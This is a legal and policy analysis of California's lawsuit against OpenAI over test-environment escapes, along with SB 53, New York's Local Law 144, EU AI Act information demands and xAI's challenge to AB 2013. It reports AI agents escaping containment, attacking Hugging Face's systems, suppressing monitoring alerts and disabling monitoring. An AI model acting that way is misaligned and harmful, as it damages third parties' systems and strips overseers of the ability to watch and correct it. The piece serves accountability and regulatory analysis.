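No court has ruled on either claim, and some of the facts may be disputed. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In Simon Willison's timeline, OpenAI had found a break-in to its own infrastructure before the two companies made the connection. These accounts may describe different events, but the dates matter for judging how attentive OpenAI was.

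The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim. A judge can compare what OpenAI told the public about its tests with its alert logs from the same weeks. For the nuisance claim, a judge would have to weigh the risk of future attacks against the benefits of research, and OpenAI can argue that the attack on Hugging Face harmed one company, not the public.

OpenAI also says that Bonta is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This has some truth. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web, and Johnson notes testimony from METR that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems or on written instructions to control the models they test. But other companies' failures wouldn't make OpenAI's statements about its own tests true, and would be a better argument for investigating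 those companies as well.

**What a court could order.** The state wants civil penalties, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and an order to make OpenAI change its practices. According to IBTimes UK, the penalty it requests is $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

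This is less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be much higher for misleading statements, because a court may count each time one reached the public as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

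The order to change practices could matter more than the money. It could also repair the failure of disclosure that Bonta complains about:

> Within 30 days, OpenAI will publish a list of every loss of control since 1 January 2026. For each one, the list will give the date it happened, the date it was discovered, the type of system reached and whether OpenAI notified the system's owner. OpenAI will update the list every month.

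The list could leave out victims' names and any flaw that its owner hasn't fixed.

Time is the main obstacle. California's public nuisance case against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Most suits are much faster, but even a year is a long time when developers replace models every few months. Bonta could ask for a temporary order while the case continues, but he would have to show early on that he is likely to win. A settlement would be quicker still, although OpenAI might insist on admitting nothing, which would leave other developers unsure what the law requires.

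By suing, the state has gained the power to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI has the same power, and a judge can punish either side for refusing. If OpenAI did withhold information, the state could uncover it this way. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so the suit may produce tips that the state would ideally have had before suing.

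### Does the suit rely on SB 53?

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and the reported penalty is not SB 53's, so the state is not suing mainly to collect a fine under SB 53. It could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice. Bonta claims that OpenAI broke its own policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework. Press accounts of the two claims don't mention this indirect use of SB 53, so it is too early to conclude either that the law plays no part or that a court will soon interpret it.

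The choice of laws suggests that SB 53 was a poor fit for the attack. Its reporting duty arguably never applied, as Arnold and Llerena also concluded. They also point out that nobody can judge whether a model deceived its developer without the information a report is supposed to provide. A company that investigates less therefore has more reason to say it doesn't know whether the duty applies.

General consumer law covers misleading statements about testing, whether or not anyone was hurt and however much computing power the model used. But it applies only after a company has said something misleading, and it doesn't specify in advance what developers must publish or when. If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report escapes from test environments, the state could have had a dated list of them by August without a subpoena.

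The suit also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites a later paper in which OpenAI found that more capable models were harder to supervise. Bonta is entitled to use public evidence, and it would be strange to ignore it, but a lawyer at another company could reasonably decide that not publishing such findings is safer. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones.

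An attorney general can reduce this problem by seeking lower penalties for developers that promptly disclose misconduct and higher penalties for those that conceal it. The penalty should still exceed what the developer gained from the misconduct. Otherwise, a developer could break into other people's systems, disclose it promptly, and still profit. A compulsory list of incidents would help more, because every developer would then have the same amount to lose.

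### Local Law 144 and the meaning of silence

New York City has been enforcing a publication duty for algorithms for longer. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them audited for bias every year and to post a summary of the results. They must also notify job applicants. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects that group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

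In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit summaries from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. If an employer decides that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than the interview, it doesn't need an audit and doesn't have to tell anyone about that decision. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an applicant finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one outside the law's scope or is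 ignoring the law.

The audits that employers did post may also make the tools look fairer overall than they were. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result had a reason to decide that its tool was out of scope and not post the audit.

The city did little to resolve the uncertainty. New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, 75% didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found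 at least 17 potential cases.

The 17 are only potential violations, since the auditors faced the same question about scope as the students. Still, finding 17 in 32 is very different from finding one in 32. The result also suggests that an office shouldn't wait for complaints. Applicants rarely know that an algorithm rejected them, just as the public rarely knows about an AI developer's internal tests.

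SB 53 leaves less to the developer's discretion, because its threshold for computing power is a number. But a developer still decides when it has substantially modified a model, whether customers have a model mainly to evaluate it and whether deception during a test increased catastrophic risk. Both laws could make silence informative by requiring a short public statement from anyone who decides that a duty doesn't apply:

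> We updated this model on 4 May. We did not publish a new transparency report because no score on our dangerous-capability tests rose by more than 2 points and we did not change any safeguard.

A regulator can check that statement in an afternoon. If it is false, the developer has made a misleading claim, which is usually easier to prove than an unrecorded wrong decision. The statement adds little work for the developer, who has to make the decision anyway. Checking statements wouldn't catch a company that publishes nothing, so the regulator would also need to compare a list of known models with a list of statements.

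### The EU's power to demand information

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The demand must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the developer has to provide and set a deadline. The EU's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. This can clarify what a vague request would mean before there is a dispute about whether the answer was adequate.

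The Commission can fine a developer, up to the Act's usual maximum, for ignoring the request or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. To fine a developer for an incomplete answer, the Commission would only have to prove that the developer left out requested information, not that the model was dangerous or that anyone had suffered harm. If California had the same power and could prove Bonta's account of the subpoena, it could fine OpenAI for the answer alone.

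The power has limits. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the Act, so a developer asked about the documentation for one of these models could dispute which obligations already apply. Developers can also respond to preliminary findings and challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may take years.

Article 91 also doesn't require the Commission to announce its requests, so when it announces none, the public can't tell whether it has made none or several developers are answering privately. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to hand over sensitive records, but the Commission could still publish a yearly count of requests, late answers and fines without naming anyone.

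Information obtained in Europe could eventually help authorities elsewhere. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. A company might then find it harder to withhold details of an incident from one regulator after disclosing them to another.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

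A developer that doesn't want to publish can challenge the requirement itself. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must describe, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted or personal material.

xAI sued Bonta in federal court three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI's argument has two main parts.

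**Trade secrets.** The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. xAI argues that its datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public", so forcing it to describe them would destroy that value. But AB 2013 requires a summary, and a rival gains little from reading that a model learned from public web pages and licensed books, although an exact list of sources could be worth a lot. xAI's claim is therefore stronger if the law requires more than a general description.

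*Monsanto* also helps explain why preconditions can be safer than plain duties. The company had submitted data on its pesticides to get permission to sell them. The court found no taking of data submitted after the law made clear that the government could disclose it, because the company had accepted disclosure in return for a benefit. California can make a similar argument about developers that release a model after AB 2013 took effect. But the Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that selling raisins was not a special government benefit of this kind, and xAI could argue the same about selling an AI model.

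The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are more lenient when a law requires businesses to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products. California would say that the source of a dataset is a plain fact. xAI can answer that there is fierce public debate over which data a company should use and whether it should pay for it.

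In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. This was a significant defeat for xAI because the law could apply in the meantime, but the judge did not make a final ruling on whether the law was constitutional.

SB 53 is better protected than AB 2013 against the trade-secret argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets, which AB 2013 does not. It may be more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Those reports called for opinions on controversial subjects. A safety framework also contains opinions, such as how much risk is acceptable, though test results, such as how many times a model passed a biology test, are facts.

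A drafter can reduce the legal risk by requiring facts first. A requirement to state the test, the score, the threshold and the decision is easier to defend than a requirement to explain why the risk is acceptable. If a court struck down the requirement to explain, a severability clause could keep the requirement to report scores in force.

### The federal order against state AI laws

Developers may also escape a state's requirement if the federal government overrides it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. The list was to include laws that compel disclosures in ways that might violate the First Amendment. The order also told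 officials to consider withholding some broadband funding from states with such laws. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state rules.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute. To stop SB 53, either the task force would have to persuade a court that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law, or Congress would have to pass a law overriding it. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Congress remained deadlocked. California officials were still applying SB 53 that month, when they decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's reporting threshold.

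The order can still weaken enforcement even if it never leads to a court victory. A state may hesitate to bring its first SB 53 suit if losing could get the law struck down, and a developer may delay expensive compliance work if it expects Congress to override the requirement. Both effects would be hard to detect from outside, and there is no good evidence that the order explains the silence over GPT-5.3-Codex.

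A reasonable argument for a single national rule is that developers sell the same model in every state and gain nothing from filing three slightly different reports. OpenAI prefers that states pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told the Guardian that he wanted a federal law with mandatory safety standards and expected an opportunity to pass one in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

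The details of any federal law would matter more than whether it replaced state laws. If it set aside SB 53 but left general consumer protection law in place, California Attorney General Rob Bonta could still sue a developer for misleading the public about its tests. But unless the federal law also required publication, a developer could avoid that risk by saying nothing about its tests.
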